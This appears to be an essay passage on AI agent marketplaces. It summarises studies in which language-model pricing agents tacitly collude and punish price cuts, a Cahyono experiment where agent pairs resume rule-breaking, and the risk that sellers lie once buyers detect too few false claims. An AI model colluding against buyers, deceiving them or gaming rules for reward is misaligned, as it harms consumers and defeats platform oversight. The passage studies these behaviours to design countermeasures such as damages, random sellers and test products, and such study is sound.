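Reputation can also harm buyers when sellers use it to discipline one another. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price and 4 at a competitive price. One can earn 18 in one round by undercutting the other, after which both charge the competitive price forever. The seller who undercuts gains 8 now and loses 6 in every later round, so keeping prices high is more profitable if the discount factor is at least about 0.57. The calculation has the same form as the one for honesty, but here sellers are punished for offering buyers a lower price.

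Software agents learned such behaviour before anyone used language models to set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning agents consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. They punished price cuts for a time and then gradually returned to high prices.

Language models can collude without that training. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, summarizes *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4 agents raised prices above the competitive level although nobody told them to collude. The agents kept written plans from round to round. When the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's plans with notes about avoiding a price war, its next price rose, which shows that the text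 in its memory directly affected its price.

The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions always had memory, so the experiment tested the effect of communication. When GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other, they tried to coordinate more and asked for higher prices. The average trade price rose only from $87.71 to $90.52, and the margins of error overlap. The sellers' average total profit fell from $613 to $451, so trying to collude didn't clearly benefit them.

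More recent experiments suggest that collusion depends heavily on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 different time horizons and different access to rivals' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with short horizons | About 0% |
| Two with long horizons | 22% |
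| One with a long horizon, one with a short one | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three with long horizons | 36% |
| Four with long horizons | 11% |
| Five with long horizons | 3% |

Records of past conduct helped these sellers keep prices high, and so did the same patience that keeps a seller honest with buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), most of the pricing strategies that GPT-5-mini generated resembled "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other side defects and then punishes it. Two of the strategies earned nearly as much profit as perfect collusion would.

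Garra's own experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 produced weaker collusion than the GPT-4 study did. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but didn't eliminate collusion. Charging agents the damages they could expect to pay for overpricing brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller that set random prices had the largest effect.

Cahyono's experiment shows that replacing one offender may not be enough to stop rule-breaking. While the reward continued, a pair with one new member resumed breaking the rule within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini. The agents complied once Cahyono made it possible by letting them send complete logs, and they accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A marketplace where agents inspect each other's products could face a similar problem if proper inspections are too difficult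 and both sides earn money from approval.

Marketplace designers therefore face a tradeoff. Barriers to new accounts make it harder for sellers to escape a bad record, but they can also protect existing sellers from the competition that breaks up collusion. A platform could reduce this conflict by publishing whether sellers' claims were true while giving rivals less detail about past prices. It could also admit new sellers that post a deposit, instead of making them wait.

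### The case for strategic honesty

A buyer who learns about the gearbox fault before paying is equally protected whether the seller values honesty or fears losing trade, and buyers can't see a seller's motives anyway. Keppo and colleagues argue similarly in the case of collusion that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them, and that competition authorities already act on what firms do because they can't verify how executives think. A marketplace that had to establish each agent's motives before letting it trade might never open. The fear of losing trade also restrains agents with bad motives, which an appeal to their character would not do.

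This is a good reason to accept strategic honesty where detection is reliable, but only as long as it stays reliable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the car seller tells the truth as long as buyers discover at least 26% of lies. If detection fell from 50% to 30%, sellers would behave just as before, so the platform would see no warning in their conduct. If it then fell to 25%, lying would become profitable. If many sellers used the same model and faced similar payoffs, they might all start lying at about the same time.

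A platform therefore needs to measure how often buyers detect false claims instead of inferring it from a low number of complaints. It could list test products with known false claims, refund anyone who bought them, and count how many buyers noticed. The test claims would have to become subtler as agents got better at deception, or the platform would measure only how well buyers catch clumsy lies.
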